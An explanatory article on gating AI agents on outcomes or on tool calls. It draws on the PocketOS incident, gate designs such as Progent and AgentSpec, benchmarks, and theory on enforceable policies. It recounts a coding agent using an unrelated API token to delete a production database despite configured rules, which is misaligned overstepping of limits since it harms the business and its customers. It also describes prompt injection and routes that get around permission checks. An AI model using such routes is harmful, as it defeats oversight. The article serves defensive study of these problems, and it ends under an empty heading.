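# Gating AI agents on outcomes rather than on actions: how far it is feasible

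## What it means to gate an AI agent on outcomes

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions in software or in the physical world. It may repair a program, pay invoices, book a trip or steer a robot. Its mistakes can delete files or spend money, so developers put checks, called gates, between the agent and whatever it can change. A gate allows an action, blocks it, or holds it until a person or another program decides. A tool-call gate checks the request that the agent sends, while an outcome gate checks the state of the world that the action would produce or has just produced.

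### Tool calls and states

A language model on its own produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains how that text leads to action. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a format for its arguments. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, such as "send email" with an address and a message as arguments. Ordinary code outside the model runs the operation and returns the result, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer. Because the model never runs anything in the developer's systems itself, a gate can check each request before it is executed. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, which is the simplest kind of tool-call gate.

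Tools vary widely in how much they can do. A calendar tool may do one thing, while a shell tool runs any command a person could type into a terminal. A single tool name therefore covers deleting a folder, editing a program and sending a request to another company's servers.

The basic object of an outcome gate is the state, meaning the facts about the world or a system at one moment, as far as the gate represents them. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) takes two more terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines within safe limits. The dynamics are a rule that gives the chance of each next state, given the current state and an action. The failure set contains the states that must not occur. In the paper's example, a shopping assistant has to keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, so the failure set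 is every balance below that line. The same call to buy something for $200 is harmless when the balance is $5,000 above the line but causes a failure when it is $100 above.

### The PocketOS incident

Car rental firms use software from PocketOS, a small company, to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database (date from Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). The agent was the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion a day later in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

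By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the service that is supposed to be separate from the production system customers use. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to Railway's programming interface. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed storage to be deleted. The agent sent a single "volumeDelete" request with the identifier of a volume that held the production data. According to Crane, the data and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

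The project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, but these were instructions in the model's input. No code outside the model enforced them, so they do not count as a gate. It is less clear why the agent's deletion affected production. Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. When Crane later asked the agent why it had happened, it generated the explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its own action is weak evidence about the cause, but this one fits the identical names.

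Accounts conflict on how much data PocketOS permanently lost. Crane wrote his first post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when he had restored the service from a three-month-old backup and Railway still could not tell him whether the data was recoverable. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was back with "all their data", and Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), described the restoration as apparently complete. A legal commentary on Mondaq also reports that the data was recovered, after an outage of more than 30 hours. Techzine, however, reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past months' data. This matches Crane's first post, so it most likely describes the situation before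 the recovery.

Crane and Railway disagree on two further points. Crane said the backups were deleted with the volume because Railway stored them on it, and he quoted Railway's documentation saying so. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies for disaster recovery. Crane also wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab lists more limited kinds of token, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

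### The two rules

Write $c$ for a tool call, with its name and arguments, and $k$ for its context: which agent is asking, on what task, after which earlier calls. A tool-call gate is a function

$$g(c, k) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{block}, \text{hold}\}.$$

For an outcome gate, write $s$ for the current state, $a$ for the proposed action, $F$ for the set of forbidden states and $h$ for the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the gate considers. The rule is

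$$\text{allow } a \text{ in } s \quad \text{only if} \quad P(\text{reach } F \text{ within } h \text{ steps} \mid s, a) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a limit that somebody has to choose, say one in a thousand.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how to work out the probability for a single step. In their simplest case, leaving out a reward term, it is

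$$P(\text{harm} \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, P(\text{harm} \mid s').$$

For each possible next state $s'$, the gate multiplies the probability of reaching $s'$ by the probability that $s'$ is harmful, then adds up the results. If each state is either harmful or not, the sum is the probability of reaching a harmful state. The first factor comes from a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the proposed action. The second comes from a safety specification, which defines what counts as harm. The true probabilities are unknown, so a real gate compares an estimate of the sum, or an upper bound on it, with $\varepsilon$.

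Over several steps, the probability also depends on what the agent does next. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates the usual definition from the older literature on "shields" for automated decision-makers. This definition assumes that after the action being assessed, the agent does its best to stay out of $F$. If the agent does anything else, its risk is higher than the calculated probability.

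If every available action exceeds a fixed risk limit, the gate blocks them all, which amounts to choosing inaction. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer can cause the crash. The shield in *Towards Responsible AI* avoids this problem by using a relative test: it allows an action if its probability of avoiding the unsafe states is at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the best available probability. Suppose the best action avoids them with probability 0.9. A fixed limit of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ on the probability of reaching an unsafe state would block every action, but the shield with $\lambda = 0.9$ would allow any action that avoids them with probability at least 0.81.

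In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted a volume by sending Railway's interface a "curl" command, a standard way to make a web request from a terminal. A tool-call gate that checked only the tool's name would have found "shell", which coding agents use constantly. A more careful gate could have searched the arguments for "volumeDelete" and held every match for approval, or blocked any token that nobody had issued for the task. Either rule would have stopped this request, so the incident does not prove that tool-call gates cannot work. But the call did not show which environment the volume belonged to, because the identifier is an arbitrary string. A person approving the held call might well have made the same guess as the agent.

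An outcome gate would have had to look up the identifier and find out what depended on that volume. It would not have needed a certain answer. If it had estimated a 10% chance that the volume served production, and $\varepsilon$ had been set at one in a thousand, the deletion's risk would have been 100 times the limit.

That calculation depends on how $F$ is defined. If $F$ is "the production database is unavailable", its true probability was close to one, and the gate would have blocked the deletion. If $F$ is "no copy of the customers' data exists anywhere", the offsite copies lower its probability. Railway did get the data back, so a gate using the second definition might have allowed the deletion even with perfect information, and the rental firms would have had the same disruption that Saturday.

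### Three moments for checking an outcome

A gate can use a world model to predict an action's outcome and check it before execution. Because the action hasn't happened yet, blocking it causes no loss beyond the lost work. But the check is only as reliable as the world model's predictions, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found that current predictions are not reliable enough, especially at longer horizons.

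The second possibility is to run the action where its changes can still be discarded, and to inspect them before commit, the moment at which they become lasting. Engineers call this staging the action, which is different from using a staging environment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this type, EffectMatch, in *Beyond Approved Actions*. In their example, an application approves marking invoice 4711 as paid. The database makes the update inside a transaction, a group of changes that it can still cancel as a whole. A trigger, which is a rule that the database runs automatically, also inserts a notification that no one approved. EffectMatch compares the actual changes with the approved ones, finds the extra one and cancels both. The gate doesn't have to predict the changes, which removes a large source of error, but this works only for actions that some system can carry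 out without committing them. Railway had a similar feature for infrastructure changes, which let a user collect them, review the differences and then deploy. The agent's request bypassed this feature by going straight to the programming interface.

A gate that runs after commit checks what has actually happened. It can stop the agent's next step or start a repair, but it cannot prevent the change it has just detected. At PocketOS, Crane learned of the outcome through text messages as systems went down. How useful a late check is depends on whether anything can still be reversed. A scheduled deletion can be cancelled before it runs, but data deleted immediately can be recovered only if another copy exists.

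### Why gate on outcomes at all

The main argument for outcome gates is that a rule about the resulting state applies to every route to that state, including routes nobody thought of. A route is any action or sequence of actions that leads to a given outcome, and most outcomes worth forbidding have several. With tool-call gates, somebody has to list the routes and keep the list complete. Railway's dashboard delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, so anyone who had tested it would reasonably have concluded that volume deletions were reversible. But the agent used the programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately, a gap that Railway closed after the incident. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in the coding agent OpenCode, whose Plan mode restricts the built-in file editor but leaves the shell available, and the shell can change the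 same files.

The converse problem is that one call can lead to different outcomes. In the invoice update, the call was fine, but the database added something to it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give another example. An agent diagnosing a failed release may select an unreviewed version of a program, and it may direct customer traffic to the selected version, but it must not do both unless a review comes in between. The call that redirects the traffic is identical in the safe history and the unsafe one. A gate without memory therefore has to allow the call in both or block it in both, and a check of the final state finds the violation only after both changes have taken effect. A tool-call gate can avoid this by recording earlier calls. But it is then tracking state, namely whether an unreviewed version is live,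 so in practice the two kinds of gate overlap.

### What an outcome gate requires

An outcome gate can cover every route to a forbidden outcome only if certain conditions hold. Someone has to define the outcome in terms that a program can evaluate, and the two readings of "data loss" at PocketOS show how much the wording matters. The gate must then be able to predict the outcome or inspect it. Inspection works only within what Zhang and colleagues call an observation boundary, the set of records and channels in which the gate can detect every change. Their system refuses to start an operation if it finds that changes could leave this boundary by a route it can neither observe nor block. The gate must also be placed where all routes pass. One built into Cursor alone would have missed a deletion sent from another program on the same computer.

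The check also has to finish before the action commits, and nine seconds is not long for a person who must first work out what a volume identifier refers to. The harm has to occur within the period the gate predicts. Zhao and colleagues note that an action can look safe at the current step but lead to irreversible consequences later, and a gate that predicts only one step ahead will approve it.

The last condition is attribution, which means tracing a change to the action and the agent that caused it. Without it, a gate can detect a bad state but cannot determine which action to cancel or which agent to stop. Railway's interface treated the agent's request like a command from a person or a deployment script, because the token was valid and nothing else in the request identified its origin. Attribution is harder when outcomes are gradual. If the shopping assistant makes six purchases of $100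 from an account that is $550 above the line, the sixth takes the balance below it, but most of the spending came from the first five.

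## How tool-call gates work and which routes they miss

A tool-call gate only has to receive each request before it runs and apply a rule to it. Nobody has to define an outcome, predict it or trace it to its cause. However, the gate stops only the routes its rules describe, and how many others stay open depends mostly on which tools the agent has.

### From request to decision

A tool-call gate must first intercept the call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to do this. A developer can build the gate into the agent as a library, or a user can leave the agent's code unchanged and send its traffic through a proxy, a separate program that relays each request. The proxy is easier to install, but it can't check calls to the agent's built-in tools because those calls don't pass through it.

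The gate then parses the call into a tool name and arguments. This is trivial when the arguments are a recipient and an amount, but harder for a shell, where the only argument is a line of text that may contain several commands. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a gate that splits such a line into commands and lets it run without asking the user only if every command is allowed. The gate also asks the user if it can't fully parse the line.

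The gate next matches the call against its rules. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in terminal agents: a deny list blocks some commands, an allow list lets others through, and everything else goes to a person or a second model. Claude Code also lets users write explicit ask rules. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Progent also checks its "forbid" rules before its "allow" rules. It blocks calls that match no rule, while Claude Code handles them according to the user's chosen permission mode.

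Finally, the gate runs the call or refuses it. In Progent, a refusal can end the run, bring in the user or return an error message to the model. By default, it returns a message giving the reason and suggesting "other tools or arguments". Asking a person is slow, so some gates use a model instead. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes one of these, Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews shell commands without seeing any tool outputs. According to the paper, Anthropic says the classifier missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

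### Making the rules more precise

The crudest rule specifies only a tool. The gate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) goes slightly further by having a language model read each tool's description once and label the tool by type of action, sensitivity of data and whether it affects anything outside. Users then choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, and the strictest matching rule applies. But the labels describe what a tool can do in general, so every call to a tool gets the same labels. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) shows why this is too coarse, using the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to zero shuts the program down, and a gate can detect this only by checking the call's argument.

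Progent's rules therefore put conditions on the arguments. A policy $P$ is a list of rules, and it decides on a call $c$ as follows:

$$P \text{ permits } c \iff \text{no forbid rule in } P \text{ matches } c \ \text{ and } \ \text{some allow rule in } P \text{ matches } c.$$

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent carrying out a to-do list from Alice's email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants in data so that the model will treat it as an instruction. The injected instruction is to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The policy at that point allows the agent to read the 20 most recent emails and send Slack messages to the user's own account. No rule allows it to send email, so the gate blocks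 the forwarding, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

A policy this narrow suits only one task, so a language model writes it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. If the new policy permits only calls that the current one already permits, Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true together, compares the two policies. An injected email may mislead the model that writes the policy, but it can't add a permission without triggering this check.

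On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks against agents doing office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agents remained about as good at their tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in their main tests, so these reductions came from the policies rather than the approval step. The first policy, without later updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%, and human review of every expansion brought it to zero. With an older defence that selects whole tools and ignores their arguments, more attacks succeeded and agents completed fewer tasks.

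Some gates also check where an argument came from, because even a permitted value may come from an untrusted source. An email address is the same string whether the user typed it or an attacker planted it. *ToolFence* (2026) labels each argument as coming from the user, from a named tool or from the model. The procedure in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) finds the label by looking for an exact match in the user's input, then in earlier tool outputs, then for a recognisable transformation of a known value. If the origin is still unclear and the argument carries authority, the gate treats it as untrusted. A language model classifies the remaining cases. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) feed labels like these into fixed rules, which makes the final decision repeatable. But a model supplies some of the labels, and if it gets one wrong, the rules will use the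 wrong label.

The third refinement is to look up the current state. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a set of checks and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and asks the user if not. The call contains only a name, so the gate has to look up whether that person is a verified family member. Another rule stops a robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, because the action is "pour" whether the target is a houseplant or a laptop. This rule covers 96 of the risky scenarios in the test set.

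With AgentSpec's rules in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues wrote those rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that such rules can express known hazards but is little evidence of how they handle hazards nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, they stopped 87% of the risky code in the rest, though some protected only the files that had appeared in the examples. For the robot, the generated rules caught 71% of the hazards, and one of them banned pouring altogether.

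### A test on airline bookings

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how state-checking rules affect an agent that is not under prompt injection attack. They used the airline tasks in $\tau^2$-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The agent has the airline's policy in its instructions, but the tools don't enforce it. The cancellation tool, for instance, will cancel any existing reservation. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported an error.

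The researchers added four gates, each a short program that reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One blocks cancellations that aren't allowed because of the fare, timing, insurance or segments already flown. The others check baggage charges, block changes to the number of passengers and stop the agent from changing a record it hasn't read. If a gate crashes, the call goes through. This avoids blocking valid calls, but a bug that crashes the gate can also let through calls it should block.

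The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and attempted each of 50 tasks five times. The gates rejected 132 calls across 83 of the 250 trials. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with 15 new random seeds, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks on which a gate fired at least once, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

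In one task that shows the benefit of reading the database, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several models and settings, the agent handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs with gates and in at most one of 16 without them. A better prompt probably wouldn't have helped, since the model was wrong about the facts of the booking rather than about the rule.

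The gates varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were right, but only two of 42 by the baggage gate were, a precision of 5%. They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the gain. That is hard to reconcile with their removal test, in which taking this gate out of a five-gate version lowered success by only two points, although differences that small may be noise. Removing any one of the other gates raised success by three to six points.

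Blocking a bad call doesn't complete the task. On one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but it fell on three tasks where gates fired, and nobody has repeated that run. For the main result, the researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had developed them for, and the repeat used new seeds but the same tasks. Each rejection also includes a reason that acts as a hint, so some of the gain may come from the hint rather than the block.

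### Speed, repeatability and records

Rules like these take almost no time to run. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions for a coding agent's action, in runs that lasted 25 seconds on average. The rules also need no forecast when the agent acts, because a person made it when writing the rule. The pouring rule, for example, relies on its writer's knowledge that water damages laptops.

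The same call in the same state always gets the same decision, which makes errors easy to find and fix. This consistency let Reddy and colleagues identify the baggage gate as the faulty one. It also lets developers check a set of rules before using it. In *ActGov*, a solver searches every combination of the facts the rules can mention for one that would break a safety requirement, and the system deploys the rules only if the solver finds none. The guarantee depends on whether those facts include everything relevant to safety.

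A gate can also log every decision. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes Aegis, a gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. For each call, Aegis records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, so an investigator can later establish what the agent requested and how the gate responded. In the reported tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

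### Coverage

None of this helps with a call that no rule describes. Let $R_O$ be the set of routes by which an agent could reach an outcome $O$, and $C_O$ the routes that the rules catch. Then

$$\text{coverage}(O) = \frac{|C_O|}{|R_O|}.$$

Coverage differs from recall, which depends on how often each route turns up in the test cases. A gate that catches only the most common route will have high recall on a benchmark where agents nearly always take that route. 90% coverage also doesn't mean 90% less harm, because an agent that tries another route after each refusal will eventually find one the rules miss. Progent's default refusal message recommends trying something else. This is reasonable in a system that blocks every unlisted call, but with a deny list the same message would direct the agent towards the routes the list misses. A rule that judges each call alone also misses bad results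 built from several permitted calls.

Chen and Lin tested 1,709 deny lists from real projects and found that 69.0 to 98.6% did not fully block what they were meant to block.

The main reason is that the shell can run many programs that produce the same result, so nobody can list all of $R_O$ or even say how large it is. Matching a command's text is also an unreliable way to determine its effect. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) uses two simple rules for deciding whether a shell command might change a file. The first searches for nine fixed pieces of text. It flags harmless commands that contain one of them and misses changes that a command makes indirectly. The second treats every shell call as a possible change, so it misses nothing but also flags every command that only reads. More elaborate matching reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic's documentation says that a deny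 or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", and recommends a sandbox, a closed-off environment whose limits on files and network access don't depend on the command's wording.

More than one tool may also be able to reach the same resource. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the built-in file tools and the shell reach the same files by separate paths, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. OpenCode's Plan mode has the same gap.

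Blocking any call that isn't explicitly allowed keeps forgotten routes closed. This works well when each tool does one thing. With a shell, a single broad allow rule permits everything the shell can do, while a list of exact commands narrow enough to be safe stops the agent from doing much of its ordinary work.

It is much easier to gate every route when the agent has only a few narrow tools. The airline agent can cancel a reservation only by calling the cancellation tool, so one rule on that tool is enough. This is probably a large part of why the cancellation gate did so well. A bank or an airline can limit its customer-service agent to a short list of tools like this. Limiting a coding agent this way would remove most of its usefulness, which comes from the generality of the shell.

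If several tools can reach the same resource, a developer can still send all their calls through one check. In *Metis*, Yu (2026) built an agent runtime, the software that carries out a model's calls, that sends calls to built-in tools, plugins and outside services through the same permission gate. Yu tested one authorised and one unauthorised change on each of five routes: the built-in file tool, the shell, an alias for another tool, an outside service and a plugin. All ten decisions were correct, but the test was very small. Yu chose both the routes and the cases, and checked only the gate's decisions, without executing the changes. The test shows that a shared gate can apply a rule consistently to the routes its developer has declared, but it can't reveal a route that the developer forgot.

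A check covers the most routes when it is built into the component that controls the resource. The tools in $\tau^2$-bench's retail tasks, for example, reject forbidden cancellations themselves. When Reddy and colleagues added gates in front of these tools, success did not improve.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a related arrangement with coding agents that had full shell access. The agents ran in a container, an isolated environment on the computer, that could connect only to the model's provider and a mock service. Every request to the service, however the agent composed it, had to pass through a filter that blocked forbidden requests. In 5 of 90 runs, all with the same agent (OpenCode with a DeepSeek model), the agent tried to make forbidden requests, and the filter stopped all 11 of them. Without the filter, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although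 the service itself refused three. These numbers are small. Still, the filter needed only a list of forbidden requests, not a list of the ways to send them.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys similar controls on web requests, running processes and individual objects, and notes that they cover paths a check on tool calls may miss. Their precision depends on how well someone can express a policy in terms of those requests, processes or objects. Dhuri's filter could recognise a forbidden request by its destination because no task in the experiment had a legitimate reason to contact that destination. A rule against deleting volumes at Railway's interface would have blocked every program that tried to delete one, including those of customers who had good reason to.

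## Which outcomes can be defined precisely enough to gate

A rule that blocks harmful volume deletions at Railway but allows ordinary ones has to define what makes a deletion harmful. No program can evaluate the obvious definition, "customer data is lost", because it doesn't specify whose data counts, how many copies have to be gone, or for how long.

The phrase names an outcome class, a set of states or histories that the gate treats alike. Such a class is precise enough to gate if somebody can supply four things:

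- variables that settle whether the outcome has occurred
- a way for the gate to observe those variables
- a threshold between acceptable and unacceptable values
- a time by which the gate has the answer, early enough for someone to stop or reverse the change

Write $x(s)$ for the values of the variables in state $s$, $f$ for a function that combines them into one number, and $\theta$ for the threshold. The forbidden set is then

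$$F = \{\, s : f(x(s)) > \theta \,\}.$$

Even if the gate predicts outcomes, someone eventually has to observe the variables to find out how often the predictions are right.

### Four outcomes put to the test

Daily spending over a limit comes closest to being defined precisely enough to gate without further work. The variable is the total of the day's charges, which the payment provider records in its ledger, and the limit is a number. The provider also knows the new total before it approves a charge. Someone still has to decide which amount counts when a hotel reserves $300 on a card and later charges $240, whether a new subscription counts as today's payment alone or also includes the payment committed for next month, and which time zone defines the day.

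"Production data deleted" takes more work to define, since the two readings of data loss at PocketOS can lead to different decisions. A usable rule might forbid any deletion that leaves a production database without a restorable copy less than 24 hours old. The cloud provider can look up which volumes a service uses, but it is harder to know whether a backup will restore without trying it.

Whether a confidential document is readable by outsiders can be defined precisely if "readable" refers to permissions. The variables are then the document's access list and its sharing links, the threshold is one account from outside the organisation, and the storage service can check whether a change would cross that threshold before applying it. But this check covers only the one file. An agent can paste a paragraph into an email or summarise the document for a supplier without changing the access list.

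"Customers misled" can't be defined precisely enough to gate, for three reasons. It depends on what a customer believes, and the gate has access only to the conversation. People disagree about how incomplete an answer must be before it misleads. The customer may also discover the truth months later or never.

### Contracts that describe the result

Chen and colleagues had to write definitions like these on a much larger scale for AuthorityLens, which measures what a coding agent's settings actually allow it to do. They wrote contracts for 599 outcomes, from reading a credentials file to deploying software. Each contract specifies the protected target, the initial state, the criterion for completion and anything that must stay intact, but not which tool the agent must use.

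A deletion is complete only if the intended files are gone and certain other files, which serve as controls, are still there. A deployment is complete only if the running application has changed; updating the code repository is not enough. A credential rotation, which replaces a password or key, is complete only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

Because the contracts don't specify a tool, the same definition applies to every product and every route. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the file editor but reaches the same 537 outcomes as the ordinary Build mode. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, Plan mode also removes the shell, and the count falls from 552 to 76. OpenAI's Codex reaches 599 outcomes with Full Access and 597 in Ask mode, but in Ask mode the user has to approve some requests, and the agent can bring about only 53% of the outcomes without the user's approval.

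The contracts also exposed a weak check in Codex. Codex sends certain forced deletions for review, but the agent can avoid the review by running the same deletion through a shell that is already open. The agent can therefore delete files inside the project folder without review, though Codex's sandbox still blocks deletions outside it.

For each of the 599 outcomes, the researchers carried out the operation and checked the result against the contract. This is good evidence that people can define a wide range of technical outcomes precisely. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers used synthetic data and fixed the accounts, credentials and connections in advance. A gate in a working company has to identify these itself. The contracts also describe what an agent can accomplish, not which outcomes are bad. Deleting a file is on the list whether or not anybody needs the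 file, and all 599 outcomes have equal weight.

### How finely the gate describes the state

Every contract involves a decision about which details of the world to record. Let $\varphi(s)$ be the gate's description of state $s$. The gate has nothing else to go on, so it can separate forbidden states from permitted ones without error only if

$$\varphi(s) = \varphi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; (s \in F \iff s' \in F).$$

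States with the same description must be either all forbidden or all allowed. Otherwise, the gate has to block a harmless state or allow a harmful one. The PocketOS deletion shows how much the choice of description matters. The table assumes, as the company believed that weekend, that the only usable backup was three months old.

| What the gate records | Its verdict on the deletion | Where it goes wrong |
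|---|---|---|
| Number of volumes | One fewer, like any deletion | Can't tell a test volume from the live one |
| Whether the volume serves production | Forbidden | Also blocks a planned move after someone has copied the data elsewhere |
| Whether a backup exists | Permitted | Misses the loss of three months of bookings |
| Age of the newest restorable copy | Forbidden | Depends on someone having tested the backup |

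Similarly, if the gate records only whether a service has a working key, its description is the same before and after a credential rotation that leaves the old, leaked key active. Sometimes the description must also include past events, as in Zhu and Wang's example of the unreviewed program version.

A finer description needs a separate source of observations for each added variable, and a wrong or outdated value can cause a wrong decision just as a missing one can.

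### What a gate can enforce by stopping the agent

Some outcomes can't be gated, however much detail the gate records. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) established a limit on which policies can be enforced by monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Many gates work in roughly this way, except that they usually refuse the step and let the agent continue. Allowing monitors to do that also doesn't let them enforce any more policies.

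Such a monitor has only the history so far. Let $\sigma$ be a complete history, $\sigma[..i]$ its first $i$ steps, and $\hat P(\sigma)$ the statement that $\sigma$ obeys the policy. The monitor can enforce the policy only if it judges each history separately and if every violation satisfies

$$\neg \hat P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \neg \hat P(\sigma[..i]\,\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is any continuation. There has to be a definite point at which the policy is broken and nothing that happens later can repair it. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, a narrower use of "safety" than the everyday one.

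Access control qualifies, because a forbidden access is a violation the moment it happens. "Nobody is denied a resource forever" does not, since any wait could still end. Adding a time limit in seconds makes it a safety property, but Schneider points out that a monitor still can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program.

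The spending limit has the same problem if refunds count. Suppose the day's spending, after refunds, must be under the limit at midnight. A total above the limit at three in the afternoon doesn't violate the rule, because a refund may still arrive. A violation is only certain at midnight, when it is too late to block the purchases that caused it. The gate therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, that the total before refunds always stays under the limit, so it will sometimes refuse a purchase that later refunds would have offset.

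Data loss is similar. On the Saturday after the deletion, PocketOS could not tell whether its data was gone for good, and Railway later recovered it. "Unavailable for more than an hour" can be checked after an hour, but blocking the agent's next step then doesn't restore the database. A halting gate can instead enforce a condition on the deletion itself, such as requiring a recent copy.

In Schneider's example from commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, in customer service, a gate can hold back a message with a wrong price, but blocking alone can't make an agent send a correction.

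The limit applies to monitors whose only information is the steps taken so far. A gate with a world model has more information, and Schneider's paper left open how much power that adds.

### Holding actions back

A monitor that can also suppress or insert steps can enforce more policies than one that can only halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied such monitors in *Edit Automata* and set two requirements for them. A monitor must be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of behaviour that was already acceptable.

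In one example, anyone who takes $n$ apples from a market must pay for $n$ apples, before or after taking them. A monitor that can only halt has no good response when a customer takes the apples first. If it allows this, the customer may never pay, and if it halts, it may have stopped one who would have paid. An edit automaton withholds the "take" step until the customer pays, then releases both steps together.

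Ligatti and colleagues proved that the same method works for any policy that judges finite histories one at a time. The monitor suppresses everything until the sequence so far is valid, then releases it. This works only if the delay is acceptable. If every acceptable step has to take effect before the next one arrives, and the program can attempt steps in any order, edit automata enforce exactly the safety properties, so their extra abilities don't let them enforce any additional policies.

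Agents are usually in that position, because they choose each step after reading the result of the last one. For example, a rule might forbid a service from ever having two valid keys. A careful rotation breaks this rule briefly, because the new key has to work before the agent retires the old one, so a halting gate would block every careful rotation. An edit automaton could hold back the request for a new key until the agent also asks to retire the old one, but the agent can't install a key it hasn't received. Staging partly solves this by giving the agent a provisional result while the change waits to be committed.

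A monitor may be unable to insert a step because it lacks the password or secret key that the step requires. Someone also has to work out where the monitor should hold or insert steps. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, tries to remove that burden by generating the monitor from a logical formula that states only the property. An outcome contract is similar in that it also leaves out the method. The generated monitors suppress steps and cover a class of safety properties.

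### Leaks and the histories that did not happen

All these results concern policies that can be checked against one history at a time. Checking the policy "outsiders learn nothing from the document" requires comparing histories. Suppose an agent has read a confidential plan to close a factory, and a supplier asks whether to renew a contract now. The agent answers that it might be better to wait until March. This is a leak if the agent would have answered differently had the plan said something else, and no record of the actual conversation can establish that.

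Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of histories "hyperproperties", and their examples include secure information flow and service-level agreements. Edit automata don't help here, because they too check each history separately. A developer could run the agent again on an altered copy of the plan and compare the answers. But that would test only a few of the possible alternatives, and a language model's answers may differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the plan.

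In practice, monitors enforce a stricter policy that blocks the leak along with much else. The standard example in Schneider's paper is that a program may not send any message after it has read a file. Applied to the agent, this rule would block the answer to the supplier and every harmless message for the rest of the task. To be complete, the rule must also define "send" to include every way the system can send a message, some of which may be obscure. The outcome gate therefore still needs the list of routes it was supposed to make unnecessary.

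### Harm compared with a default

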